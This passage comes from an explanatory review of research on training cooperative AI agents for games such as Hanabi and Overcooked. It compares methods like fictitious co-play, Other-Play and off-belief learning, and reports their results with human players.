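The challenge's data are also skewed towards successful games. The two-player games average 23.1 points and none scored below 1, so they appear to exclude games in which a team lost all its lives. Fukushima and Puphal's separate sample of recent games from the same website had no minimum score and averaged 18.5. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, experts averaged 23.1 points with one another and 9.1 with beginners. An agent's high scores with the challenge's proxies are therefore better evidence that it would play well with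 experienced players who share the H-Group conventions than with beginners.

### What the records leave out

An agent trained on human games can learn the players' common conventions, along with some of their usual mistakes. Players whose behaviour is rare in the data have little influence on a pooled model, even if they are perfectly consistent. A designer could give them more weight in training, but would first have to identify them.

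The released games carry no player identifiers, so nobody can tell whether two of them involved the same person. A model with memory can still learn how a player's moves relate to each other within one game, in which each player takes about 33 turns. It can't learn whether that player plays the same way the next day, or how beginners change over their first twenty games. The website's own logs do distinguish players, so this limit applies only to the released data.

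Records of people playing with one another also contain only the hints that people give. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analysed older games that 228 people had played with one of three rule-based agents. Two of the agents chose hints according to what they should lead the person to do, while the third just gave informative hints. Going by the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, 38% to 41% of the cards people played with each agent should have failed. In fact, 14% and 18% failed with the first two agents and 34% with the third. The difference also appeared among people who had played with both kinds of agent.

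These people may have used the same rule with every agent. Someone who treats a hint as a request to play the card will do well if the agent chooses hints for that purpose, and badly otherwise. A designer who had only human games to learn from would have the same problem, because those games don't show how often the rule fails when a machine gives the hints. When people partnered with an agent played a card that no hint had pointed to, the play failed 84% of the time, compared with 22% in human pairs. These figures come from different groups of players, so differences in skill may explain part of the gap.

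People may also change their rule once they know the agent. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, experts averaged 16.9 and 19.3 points in single games with the two agents, but 21.2 and 22.2 when they played repeatedly and knew which agent they had. The players and the payment differed between the experiments, so practice is only one possible explanation for the higher scores. The challenge can't test the effect of practice, because its proxies have no memory of earlier games.

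## Does training with many artificial partners prepare an agent for people?

Records of human play are expensive to collect and contain few examples of rare conventions. Artificial partners require only computing time, so a designer can make as many as the budget allows. Together, the partners should cover the range of human behaviour, as Carroll and colleagues suggested. That range is hard to achieve because agents that learn together tend to end up playing alike, and even agents that learn separately may do so if one way of playing is much easier to discover.

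### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a simple recipe called fictitious co-play:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. They differ only in the random numbers that set up their networks, but that can be enough for one to walk clockwise and another anticlockwise.
2. Save three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the version that earned about half the final score, and the finished agent. These stand in for low, middling and high skill. They need no extra training, because every agent passes through these stages anyway.
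3. Freeze all 96 versions, so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning, drawing one of the frozen versions at random as its partner for each game.

Since the partners can't learn, the new agent has to do all the adjusting. Its network has a memory, so it can take into account what its partner has done so far in the game.

Strouse and colleagues compared this agent with one trained by self-play, one from a population of 32 agents that trained with one another, and one trained with a clone of human players. They recruited 114 people in the United States, each of whom played 20 one-minute games across the five Overcooked layouts. No one played with the same type of agent twice in the same layout. Participants earned $0.10 for each dish, and their average bonus of $6.74 equals about 3.4 dishes a game.

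Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the other three agents (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Its lead was 7.8 times the standard error over the clone-trained agent, 8.2 times over the population-trained agent and 12.3 times over the self-play agent. Participants also tended to prefer it when they compared their last two partners, but by a smaller margin. This preference was clear over the self-play agent (p < 0.001), weaker over the population-trained agent (p = 0.011) and only just significant over the clone-trained agent (p = 0.047). Participants also preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-trained one, although teams with either agent delivered similar numbers of soups, so their preferences did not depend only on the score.

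The comparison with human data was undemanding. The researchers collected only five human games per layout, far fewer than Carroll and colleagues, and split them between the training clone and a test clone. The result shows that training with varied artificial partners can work better than training with a clone of very few people, but not that it works better than training with human data in general.

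Training with early versions of the partners was essential. When the new agent trained only with finished agents, its average in test games of 540 time steps fell from 10.6 to 4.7 soups with a clone of human play, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained networks. It also did much worse with people, by 14.4 times the standard error. Varying the size and memory of the training partners' networks raised the averages only to 7.0 with the clone and 3.2 with the untrained networks.

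A human beginner may be slow but is usually pursuing a goal, unlike an untrained network. But an agent can't rely on either partner, so it has to learn to manage without help.

Training with more partners helped up to a point. With the human clone, the average rose from 8.4 soups after training with 4 self-play agents to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128. Either 32 agents already covered what mattered, or additional random starting points mostly produced the same strategies.

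### Rewarding partners for being different

If chance doesn't produce enough variety, a designer can reward it directly. Maximum-entropy population training, or MEP, trains the partners to maximise

return + α × H(average policy of the population)

where α sets the weight of variety. H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible actions. If every partner in the Coordination Ring walks clockwise, the average policy is certain and H is zero. If half walk clockwise and half anticlockwise, H is log 2, or about 0.69.

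But H is also 0.69 if every partner tosses a coin at each step. The bonus is the same whether the partners differ from one another or each one behaves inconsistently, although an agent can learn to identify its partner only in the first case. The return, not the bonus, discourages pointless randomness, because erratic cooks serve fewer soups.

CoMeDi (Cross-play Optimized, Mixed-play Enforced Diversity) treats partners as different when they work badly together. It trains each new partner to score well with itself and badly with the partners already in the population. Two cooks that only take different routes to the same pot don't count as different, because they still work well together. A partner could keep its scores with others low through sabotage, by refusing to work whenever it meets an unfamiliar partner. CoMeDi adds a training step called mixed play to prevent this.

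In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested agents from both methods with 80 people on Counter Circuit and a harder version, Multi-Strategy Counter. In the harder version, the cooks can make onion or tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can spoil the pot. The MEP agent averaged 64 points on this layout, the best result there for an agent trained directly with an artificial population.

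The CoMeDi agent did badly there because its training partners had never learned to use tomatoes. A cook making onion soup and one making tomato soup can ruin the pot beyond recovery, and Liang and colleagues explain that CoMeDi tends not to include both kinds of cook in one population. It therefore left out a difference that mattered a great deal to people. Participants still rated the CoMeDi agent highly in Counter Circuit, which has only one recipe.

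### Partners with hidden preferences

Both methods still train every partner to score well in the game, but people may want other things too. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, describe a kitchen where tomatoes are further away than onions. Onion soup is faster to make, so every partner in a fictitious co-play population learned to make it. When the agent trained with these partners met a cook who preferred tomatoes, it added onions to the tomatoes already in the pot, which made the soup worthless.

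Yu and colleagues gave partners a hidden reward of the form

w₁ × (count of event 1) + w₂ × (count of event 2) + …

The events include picking up an onion, putting down a dish and delivering a soup. A partner with a large positive weight on tomatoes and a negative one on onions will make tomato soup even though it takes longer. The researchers drew the weights at random and trained each partner alongside a second agent that wanted only the normal score. They then dropped partners whose event counts were too similar and combined the rest with MEP partners to make a population of 36. The final agent trained with all 36 to maximise the normal score. It only had to learn that helping with the tomato soup is the best way to earn points with a partner that prefers tomatoes, and did not have to share that preference.

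With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the agent trained with hidden preferences averaged 278 points, against 16 to 23 for agents trained with three other kinds of population. Sixty volunteers then tested the agents in five groups, one for each layout. They first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, clearly favouring the one trained with hidden preferences.

When the volunteers then tried to score as highly as possible, the agents did about equally well on two simple layouts. The hidden-preference agent did better in Counter Circuit and in a kitchen with several recipes, where it averaged 383 points against 317 to 324 for the others. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, it was the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to a pot someone had begun filling with them, which it did 1.4 times a game. Its flexibility lost it little with people who preferred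 onions, as it scored 340, within the other agents' range of 325 to 344. These averages are rough because each layout had about a dozen people.

The method depends on the designer's list of events. A cook who dislikes crowded corners can't appear in the population if the list covers only ingredients, dishes and soups. Yu and colleagues prove that every consistent policy that doesn't adapt is optimal under some hidden reward. This guarantee is weak, because a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal. The proof doesn't show that random weights will produce the habits people have.

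### Partners from a space of styles

A population of 36 partners is still a list. Liang and colleagues' method, GAMMA, replaces the list with a model that can generate new partners. One network, the encoder, reads a recorded game and summarises a player's style as a short row of numbers, z. A second network, the decoder, uses z and the player's game so far to predict the next action. For each game, the two networks learn to maximise

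log-probability of the player's actions − β × KL(styles the encoder considers likely, standard bell curve)

The first term makes z informative about how the person plays. The second keeps the styles close to a standard bell curve, so a random draw from it usually gives a usable player. To train the final agent, the researchers draw a new z for every game, and the decoder plays the partner in that style throughout.

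GAMMA can learn from recordings of people or of artificial agents. When both started from the same MEP population, an agent trained with GAMMA averaged 88 with people on Multi-Strategy Counter, compared with 64 for one trained without it. The best version learned mainly from artificial partners, then adjusted to a few dozen human games and sampled styles from around the average human z. It beat the strongest agent trained without GAMMA by 60% in Counter Circuit and by 43% in Multi-Strategy Counter, the harder layout. When the model learned from human games alone, it improved on an ordinary clone in only one of the two layouts, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the shortage of data.

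GAMMA can blend styles it has seen but can't be relied on to produce missing ones. When it learned from the CoMeDi population, the resulting agent never used tomatoes either. Blending is also risky, because the midpoint between a cook who walks clockwise and one who walks anticlockwise may be one who hesitates. The human adjustment moves only the centre of the bell curve and leaves its width fixed, so it fits the partners' average style to people's but not how much people differ around that average.

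In the same study, an agent trained with a simple human clone did better on Multi-Strategy Counter than every agent trained directly with an artificial population. Strouse and colleagues had found the opposite in simpler kitchens. Human examples may become more useful as the number of sensible strategies grows.

### Partners written by a language model

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate different ways to play. The model writes many descriptions, such as a cook who specialises in taking onions to the pot, and selects the best. It then turns each description into a short program that can play the game. The same model checks recorded games to see whether the program behaves as described, and a second model suggests corrections. The final agent trains with the resulting programs.

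The researchers tested it with partners they had scripted by hand and never shown to the language models. The table gives each agent's score with the partner it handled worst, averaged over five training runs.

| Game | PopGen | Fictitious co-play | MEP | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting at one of four landmarks | 1.41 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.40 |
| Collecting food that needs two players | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
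| Hunting rabbits alone or stags together | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Overcooked | 31.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 11.2 |

Agents trained with PopGen partners had the highest worst-partner score in all four games, but the margin was tiny in the first two. In Overcooked, the standard deviation between runs was 44.6, larger than the average, so some runs must still have gone very badly.

Fictitious co-play scored its zeros in this kitchen because nearly all its self-play partners had learned to fetch onions, so the final agent never practised fetching them. When a test partner didn't fetch onions, the agent didn't either. This supports the explanation that extra self-play agents stopped helping in Strouse and colleagues' experiment because new starting points can keep leading to the same strategy.

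Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of different training partners in Overcooked while keeping the amount of training the same. Agents trained with one or two partners all failed almost completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the score with the worst test partner rose, peaking at 39. Adding a fourth training partner raised the average score across all test partners by 34%, and adding more made little difference. So a few well-chosen partners can prepare an agent better than dozens of similar ones, at least in a game with only a few jobs to divide.

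PopGen has not yet been tested with people. Its test partners were scripts with clearly defined roles, much like its training partners, so the test may favour it. A language model also judged whether a real player might plausibly adopt each style. The programs followed their descriptions in only about two thirds of the games that the model checked.

### Partners that must avoid something

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create variety by making a partner's usual way of playing unattractive. They pick a state of the game at random and penalise the partner for coming near it:

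reward − α / (distance from the chosen state + a small constant)

The partner can still enter the penalised state, but a cook who loses points for standing in one corridor will look for another way round. A single network receives the penalised state as an input and learns to play well under many different penalties, so it can act as many partners. The final agent plays half its training games with these partners and half with copies of itself. It earns the ordinary reward and isn't told what its partner is avoiding.

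Some states are unsuitable because the task depends on them, such as picking up a plate. A partner that avoids plates can't teach the agent much about serving soup. The researchers therefore estimate how much return each choice of state would cost and draw states with a probability proportional to

exp(−β × loss)

The training schedule raises β from 0 to 1. At first every state is equally likely, but by the end a state with a penalty three units higher than another's comes up about 5% as often.

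Kang and colleagues tested seven methods with 40 people, who each played a one-minute game with every type of agent in each of the five layouts. The State Blocking agent scored highest in all five layouts. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and participants rated it highest for coordination. A collision was an attempted move that the other cook blocked. The collision result is not fully independent of the score, because an agent that delivers more soup has a lower rate for the same number of collisions.

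The next table compares these human results with cross-play results, averaged over the same five layouts. In E3T, the agent trains with a copy of itself that acts at random 30% of the time.

| Training method | Cross-play score | Soups per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| State Blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
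| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |

State Blocking ranks first both in cross-play and with people, but the order of the other methods changes a great deal. E3T and MEP had the lowest cross-play scores but did better with people than every method except State Blocking. One layout with very high scores distorts the cross-play averages, but without it E3T would still rank second from last and fictitious co-play second.

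State Blocking also includes E3T's two main ingredients, a partner that sometimes acts at random and a network that predicts the partner's next move. When Kang and colleagues removed the partners with penalties, the cross-play average fell from 279 to 126, the same as for E3T, so those partners had more than doubled the score with unfamiliar artificial agents. With people, the difference between the two methods was 0.3 soups a game, or about 12%. We would expect a somewhat smaller difference with people, because their speed restricts how many soups a team can serve and they work around an agent's faults. Even so, a large gain with unfamiliar artificial agents is a poor guide to the size of the gain with people.

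The ranking of the older methods is uncertain. GAMMA did no better than fictitious co-play in this comparison, although Liang and colleagues had found that it improved agents trained with the same partners. Kang and colleagues tuned State Blocking's settings for each layout but kept the settings of each other method the same across layouts. Researchers who compare their own method with several older ones seldom put equal effort into all of them.

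### Is the range of human behaviour too large to cover?

Artificial partners can be very different from one another and still leave out what people do. An untrained network wanders about, and a partner with a penalty may avoid a corner for no reason that a person would recognise. In Hanabi, fictitious co-play did much worse with the human proxies than the best method that used no human data.

The number of possible partners is also enormous. Even if a game had only 1,000 situations and each partner had one fixed action for each situation, chosen from six, there would be 6¹⁰⁰⁰ possible policies, about 10⁷⁷⁸. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population of training partners.

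*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) argues that an agent must learn a best response to every possible partner but need not practise with them all, because many partners share the same best response. A coverage set is a set of agent policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response.

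Suppose an agent has four ways to play in the shared kitchen and might meet six kinds of cook. The table shows invented points per soup, with the best response to each cook in bold.

| Partner | Agent fetches onions | Agent fetches plates | Agent works alone | Agent picks a job at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches plates | **20** | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Fetches plates slowly | **16** | 0 | 12 | 8 |
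| Fetches onions | 0 | **20** | 12 | 10 |
| Fetches onions slowly | 0 | **16** | 12 | 8 |
| Picks a job at random | 10 | 10 | **12** | 10 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | **12** | 0 |

The first three agent policies form the minimum coverage set. Picking a job at random is never the best choice, so the agent needn't learn it. The agent can learn the other three policies from just three partners: one who fetches plates, one who fetches onions and one who stands still. Adding a hundred cooks who fetch plates by different routes would increase the variety of partners without teaching the agent a new response.

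This may explain why untrained networks were useful partners in fictitious co-play. Training with them taught the agent to work without relying on its partner, which is also a good response to many human beginners, so the networks didn't need to resemble those beginners. It also explains the failure with tomatoes, where all the training partners cooked onions and the agent needed only one recipe to work with them.

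However, the agent must also recognise which response a new partner needs. The slow plate-fetcher in the table calls for the same response as the fast one, but an agent that has practised only with fast cooks might mistake her for someone standing still. It would then work alone and earn 12 points instead of 16. So practice with partners who share a best response can still be useful, because it teaches the agent to recognise them. The agent also has to act before it has identified its partner. If a new partner is equally likely to fetch plates or onions, choosing either job for the first soup earns at most 10 points on average, while working alone earns 12.

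In a real game, the minimum coverage set may be very large. If a partner makes ten choices between two options, and each option needs a different reply, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of replies. An agent could perhaps learn how to reply to each choice separately, but only if its partners showed it both options each time. Nobody can calculate the full set for a game such as Overcooked, so designers have to guess which differences matter. Human data can help by showing which possible partners people resemble.

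### Partners who never change

Almost all the variety in these methods is between partners rather than within each one. Fictitious co-play uses frozen copies of each agent from three stages of its learning, so a beginner stays a beginner throughout a game. GAMMA keeps one style for the whole game, and a partner with a hidden preference for tomatoes keeps that preference. Each partner can still react to what happens in the kitchen, because its policy depends on the state of the game. E3T and State Blocking also add random actions, which resemble momentary slips. But no partner improves with practice, gets tired or spends a few minutes distracted.

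Training with many artificial partners can teach an agent to trust old evidence too much. Suppose each training partner keeps one job for a whole game, either fetching plates or fetching onions, but does the other job on one soup in ten. The agent then plays with a person who fetches plates for nine soups and switches to onions for good. Each soup changes the odds between the two jobs by a factor of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. If the agent has learned its training partners' pattern perfectly, it will need nine onion soups to bring the odds back to even. If some of its training partners had switched jobs during a game, it would have learned to give recent soups more weight.

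The experiments with people were unlikely to reveal this weakness. In three of the four studies, a game lasted one minute, and in two of those three, a participant never played with the same type of agent twice in the same kitchen.

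## Can an agent learn to rely less on private conventions?

Training with varied partners prepares an agent for many different habits. A designer can also try to stop the agent from forming arbitrary habits of its own, so that fewer of them clash with a new partner's. This requires some way to tell arbitrary habits from useful ones, but not a list of the habits people might have.

### Other-Play

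In the lever game, which has nine 1-point levers and one 0.9-point lever, self-play can settle on one of the nine because both copies of the agent learn to pull the same one. Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced with this game in 2020, prevents the copies from relying on this convention by shuffling the labels of the nine equal levers separately for each player before each training game. If the agent has learned to pull "lever 3", its copy's lever 3 is equally likely to be any of the nine.

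In general, a symmetry φ is a relabelling of the states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards of the game unchanged. Other-Play looks for the policy that maximises

the average of S(agent, φ(agent)) over all symmetries φ

Suppose the agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and otherwise pulls one of the nine. Its average score is

0.9 × q² + (1 − q)² / 9

If q is 0, the players match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points. If q is 1, they always match and score 0.9. The agent then scores 0.1 points less than in perfect self-play, but it can now score with a stranger who reasoned the same way.

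In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so there are 120 ways to relabel them. One self-play agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second. Other-Play makes such a code useless in training by shuffling the colours differently for each player. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network design as well as the random starting point. The self-play agents averaged 24.0 points with themselves but only 2.5 with one another, while the Other-Play agents averaged 23.9 and 15.3. When the agents also had to predict which of their cards were playable, the average score with one another rose to 17.7 for self-play and 22.1 for Other-Play.

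Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Teams kept their points after losing all three lives, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Each deck of cards was used once with each agent, and the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. Hu and colleagues had downloaded the self-play agent from an earlier project, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap. That agent had averaged 21.0 points in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its cross-play score was a poor predictor of its score with people.

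Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which is easy to write for Hanabi's colours but harder for a household. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) suggests that a program could learn the symmetries by observing many different agents, but it would then need varied partners again.

A correct list still doesn't remove every private convention. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours doesn't change this rule, so Other-Play didn't discourage it.

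Treutlein and colleagues found a similar problem in a game with two levers and two rounds, where players gain a point each time they choose the same lever and lose one each time they don't. They can only guess in the first round. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Two players who follow the same rule average 0.5 points over the game, but if one repeats and the other switches, they average −0.5. Both rules score equally well under Other-Play, and separate training runs produced each one about equally often.

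Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by having every designer use the same arbitrary scoring function to choose between such rules. They proved this is optimal under the formal definition of the problem, but rejected it as a real solution because the scoring function is itself a private convention. They point out that a shared preference for simple rules could justify repeating a successful choice. People may well have that preference, but the formal game doesn't include it.

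### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, changed how an agent interprets its partner's moves instead of relabelling the game. Suppose a Hanabi player learns that a card is red when the team needs a red 1. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if the player has seen no other red cards, the chance that this one is a 1 is 30%. If the partner gives this hint nine times in ten when the card is a 1 but only one time in ten when it isn't, the chance rises to

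(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%

The extra confidence depends entirely on what the player assumes about the partner. In off-belief learning, the agent acts as if a fixed, known policy, usually one that picks moves at random, had chosen all the earlier moves. A random player would be equally likely to give the hint for any red card, so the agent learns only that the card is red and stays at 30%. A private convention can't develop because the receiver would ignore it.

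For the future, the agent instead assumes that everyone will play well. The reason is easier to see in a small game where Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. The team earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and earn half a point.

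Self-play agents use the light as a code and score 10. Agents from separate runs use opposite codes about half the time, so unfamiliar pairs average about 0. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random and would take the half point rather than guess. Alice therefore removes the barrier, and the team scores 10 − 5 = 5 with any pairing. If Alice had trained to play with a random partner, she would have ended the game for 1 point, since a random Bob might guess wrong even after seeing the pet.

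Designers can reintroduce some interpretation by repeating the process. The level 2 agent interprets earlier moves as if the level 1 agent had made them, so it treats hints as meant to be useful. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way, and so on. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. The human clone learned from games on an online board game site, and the rank and colour agents tend to give hints about ranks and colours respectively.

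| Agent | With itself | In cross-play | With the human clone | With the rank agent | With the colour agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Playing without conventions lowered the level 1 agent's score with itself by about 3 points, but the agent did much better than Other-Play with the human clone. The Other-Play agents had nearly all settled on rank hints, which explains both their good cross-play and their failure with the colour agent. Other-Play could not prevent this convention because ranks and colours aren't interchangeable. Off-belief learning also brought some conventions back. Between levels 2 and 4, its agent got better with the colour agent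 and slightly worse with the rank agent, which was one of the Other-Play agents.

Off-belief learning doesn't need a list of symmetries, and in theory every training run arrives at the same policy. However, this guarantee applies only when players take turns. If they act at the same time, the designer has to put the moves in order and hide each one until both players have chosen. This works badly in the lever game, because the second player assumes that the first pulled one of the ten levers at random, which makes each 1-point lever worth 0.1 and the tenth lever only 0.09. The second player therefore picks among the nine, the first does the same, and the pair again averages about 0.11 points.

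### Conventions that people already share

Other-Play treats a convention shared by a whole country the same way as one invented by two copies of an agent. Left and right are interchangeable in the rules of driving, so a car trained with Other-Play would have no reason to keep left, even in a country where every other driver does. It might instead learn to slow down whenever it met another car.

The loss can be larger than the benefit. Suppose one of the nine 1-point levers is red, and eight people in ten pull it because it stands out. An agent that pulls the red lever averages 0.8 points. The Other-Play agent pulls the 0.9 lever and scores at most 0.18, even if the other two in ten all pull that lever too. Researchers sometimes remove such cues. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) shuffles the lever numbers so that language models can't use them to coordinate. With people, a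 designer would usually want to keep the cues.

Off-belief learning has the same weakness when it starts from a random policy. It can lose conventions such as the finesse in Hanabi, where the literal content of a hint doesn't justify the play it is meant to prompt. The theory also allows a designer to start from a clone of human play. The agent would then interpret hints as typical players in the data meant them, but the designer would again depend on records of human play.

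Reading hints literally does help with an inconsistent partner. A player who often forgets a convention can mislead an agent that relies on it, but a card hinted as red is still red. An agent that reads hints literally loses some information from good players but makes fewer mistakes with erratic ones.

### Practice in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept self-play but changed the kitchen in every game. An agent that always practises in the same kitchen can learn a sequence such as walking to the third square and pressing "interact". In a new kitchen that sequence may lead to a blank wall, so the agent has to learn what pots, plates and onions are for. Its objective is

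the average of S(agent, agent) over all the kitchens that the program can generate

The program can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. It takes the walls from one of the five classic layouts, places the pots, plates, onions and serving counters at random, and may rotate the result. Jha and colleagues excluded the five classic layouts from training and used them for testing.

In cross-play, these agents outscored agents that had trained in the test kitchens using self-play, fictitious co-play or E3T (self-play with a partner that sometimes acts at random). On 100 other new kitchens, agents trained with fictitious co-play or E3T in a single kitchen scored zero. When the multi-kitchen agents trained for a further 100 million steps in one kitchen, they improved there but got worse in new ones.

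Eighty people recruited online then played with the agents, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. The multi-kitchen agent scored significantly higher than the fictitious co-play agent (p < 0.001), although only the fictitious co-play agent had trained in these kitchens. The multi-kitchen agent scored lower than E3T, but people preferred it, rating it the most adaptive, most enjoyable and least frustrating of the agents. It also collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts readily will also follow a person's inefficient plan, which lowers the score. The agent may also lose time by moving out of people's way.

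Changing the kitchen makes habits tied to one layout useless, but it doesn't penalise a habit that works everywhere. For example, two copies of an agent could always walk clockwise and do well in every kitchen with a loop. Jha and colleagues also tested their agent in a small game in which two players had to reach different squares. It scored 0.93 out of a possible 0.96. Adding a second pair of squares that would also earn the reward gave the players more ways to coordinate, which clearly made coordination harder. The agent's score in the original arrangement fell to 0.40, though this was still ahead of fictitious co-play at 0.25.

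Jha and colleagues also varied the partner, training E3T agents across many kitchens with a partner that acted at random half the time. On the five classic layouts, these agents had an average cross-play score of 28, compared with 131 for agents trained by ordinary self-play across kitchens. The researchers attributed the low score to the extra noise and thought the agents might need larger networks and more training. Random actions are also a poor substitute for partners with different but consistent habits, so the experiment didn't rule out a better way to combine varied kitchens with varied partners.

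### Partners and kitchens varied together

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined fictitious co-play with constantly changing kitchens. They first trained several agents separately by self-play across many kitchens. They then kept frozen copies of six of them from early, middle and late in training, which gave 18 partners, and trained a new agent with these partners, changing the kitchen each time. The new agent maximises the average of S(agent, partner) over partners and kitchens.

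The agent also has to predict the next state of the game. One part of its network condenses everything it has seen so far into a row of numbers. A second part uses those numbers and the agent's own action to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, and a third uses the same numbers to choose the action. Training maximises

return − λ × prediction error

where λ sets how much prediction matters. Suppose the partner is standing at a pot with an onion. To predict whether the pot will contain another onion, the agent needs to know both how pots work and what the partner is about to do. The prediction task therefore gives it a reason to keep track of its partner even when the reward gives little guidance.

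Zhang and colleagues began with a foraging game in which two players on a grid earn a reward only when both stand on the same one of two goals. Agents trained with fixed goal positions, by self-play or fictitious co-play, failed when the goals moved. Agents trained by self-play with varied goal positions could handle the move, but they did worse with partners from other training runs. When both the goals and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as the agent trained with the combined method. Varying the environment had therefore not prevented private conventions. A rule such as "go to the upper goal" would explain this, because it works wherever the goals are but fails with a partner who prefers the lower one.

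The same thing happened in Overcooked. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some of the self-play agents trained across kitchens set off clockwise with an onion and others anticlockwise. The researchers also measured how much agents from separate runs differed in their choice of action in the same state, with 0 meaning that all agents act alike. The average was 0.30 for agents trained across kitchens and 0.31 for ordinary self-play agents trained in one kitchen. Training across kitchens reduced the differences in three classic layouts but increased them in the other two. Some of these differences may be harmless or mistakes in an unfamiliar kitchen, but the figures provide no evidence that training across kitchens generally leads separate agents to the same habits.

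In cross-play, the combined method had the highest average score on the five classic layouts, although, unlike the single-kitchen methods, it had not trained in them. It beat self-play across kitchens on another 100 new kitchens, where the single-kitchen methods failed. It also came first when paired with clones of human players.

Seventy-three people aged 19 to 72 then took part in an online study. Each was assigned to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit and played one game of 200 time steps with each of six agents in random order. Besides the combined agent, there were agents from fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi, self-play across kitchens, and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. Teams with the combined agent scored significantly higher than teams with any of the others. Participants also rated it more adaptive and less frustrating, and said it got in their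 way less.

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that the agent had learned about its partners. A simple classifier could identify from the network's internal numbers whether an artificial partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also acted on this difference. In one Coordination Ring situation, a pot needed one more onion and a nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, the agent usually used the nearer pot, apparently relying on the partner to add the last onion. With a weak partner, it was more likely to finish the other pot itself. When the researchers applied the classifier to games with people, the players it labelled as late-stage reported the most experience with Overcooked, but the relationship was weak. The researchers acknowledge that the network captures a partner's general skill better than their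 specific intentions.

### Partner variety or task variety?

The foraging results are good evidence that an agent needs to practise with varied partners and in varied places if it will meet new partners in new places. Agents that had practised with varied partners in one place performed poorly when the goals moved, and agents that had practised alone in varied places still had private conventions. If an agent will always work in the same kitchen, there is less reason to vary the kitchen in training. In Jha and colleagues' study, E3T scored higher than the multi-kitchen agent when each worked with people. Zhang and colleagues did not include E3T in their study.

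It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from varied partners, because the combined agent differed from the self-play agent in both its partners and the prediction task. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores, but the researchers did not test that version with people. They also did not report a self-play agent that practised across kitchens with the prediction task, which would have shown how much prediction helps without varied partners. The combined method also takes more computing, because the designer must train the partners before training the agent.

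The new kitchens were only partly new to the agents. Zhang and colleagues used Jha and colleagues' generator, which takes its walls from the five classic layouts, so the agents had already practised on the floor plans of both kitchens in the human study, with the equipment in other places. The task was always to make onion soup, so the results don't show whether an agent could cope with a new recipe, let alone a different kind of work.

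Both games also leave out most of the conventions people bring to cooperation. Strangers have no established rule for which goal to stand on or which way to walk round a kitchen, so an agent loses little by not knowing one. Experienced Hanabi players, however, share many such rules. Jha and colleagues suggest that their method could suit Hanabi, but neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested it there. Practice on varied tasks might make an agent's own hints easier to understand, but it would not teach the agent what a particular community means by the convention called a finesse.

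## Can an agent adapt to a person while they work together?

Varied practice teaches an agent how to respond to many kinds of partner, but the agent still has to find out which kind it is working with. One approach treats this adaptation as inference. The agent starts with a belief about how likely each type of partner is, updates that belief after each action it observes, and picks the response with the highest expected reward under the updated belief.

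### Working out a partner's type

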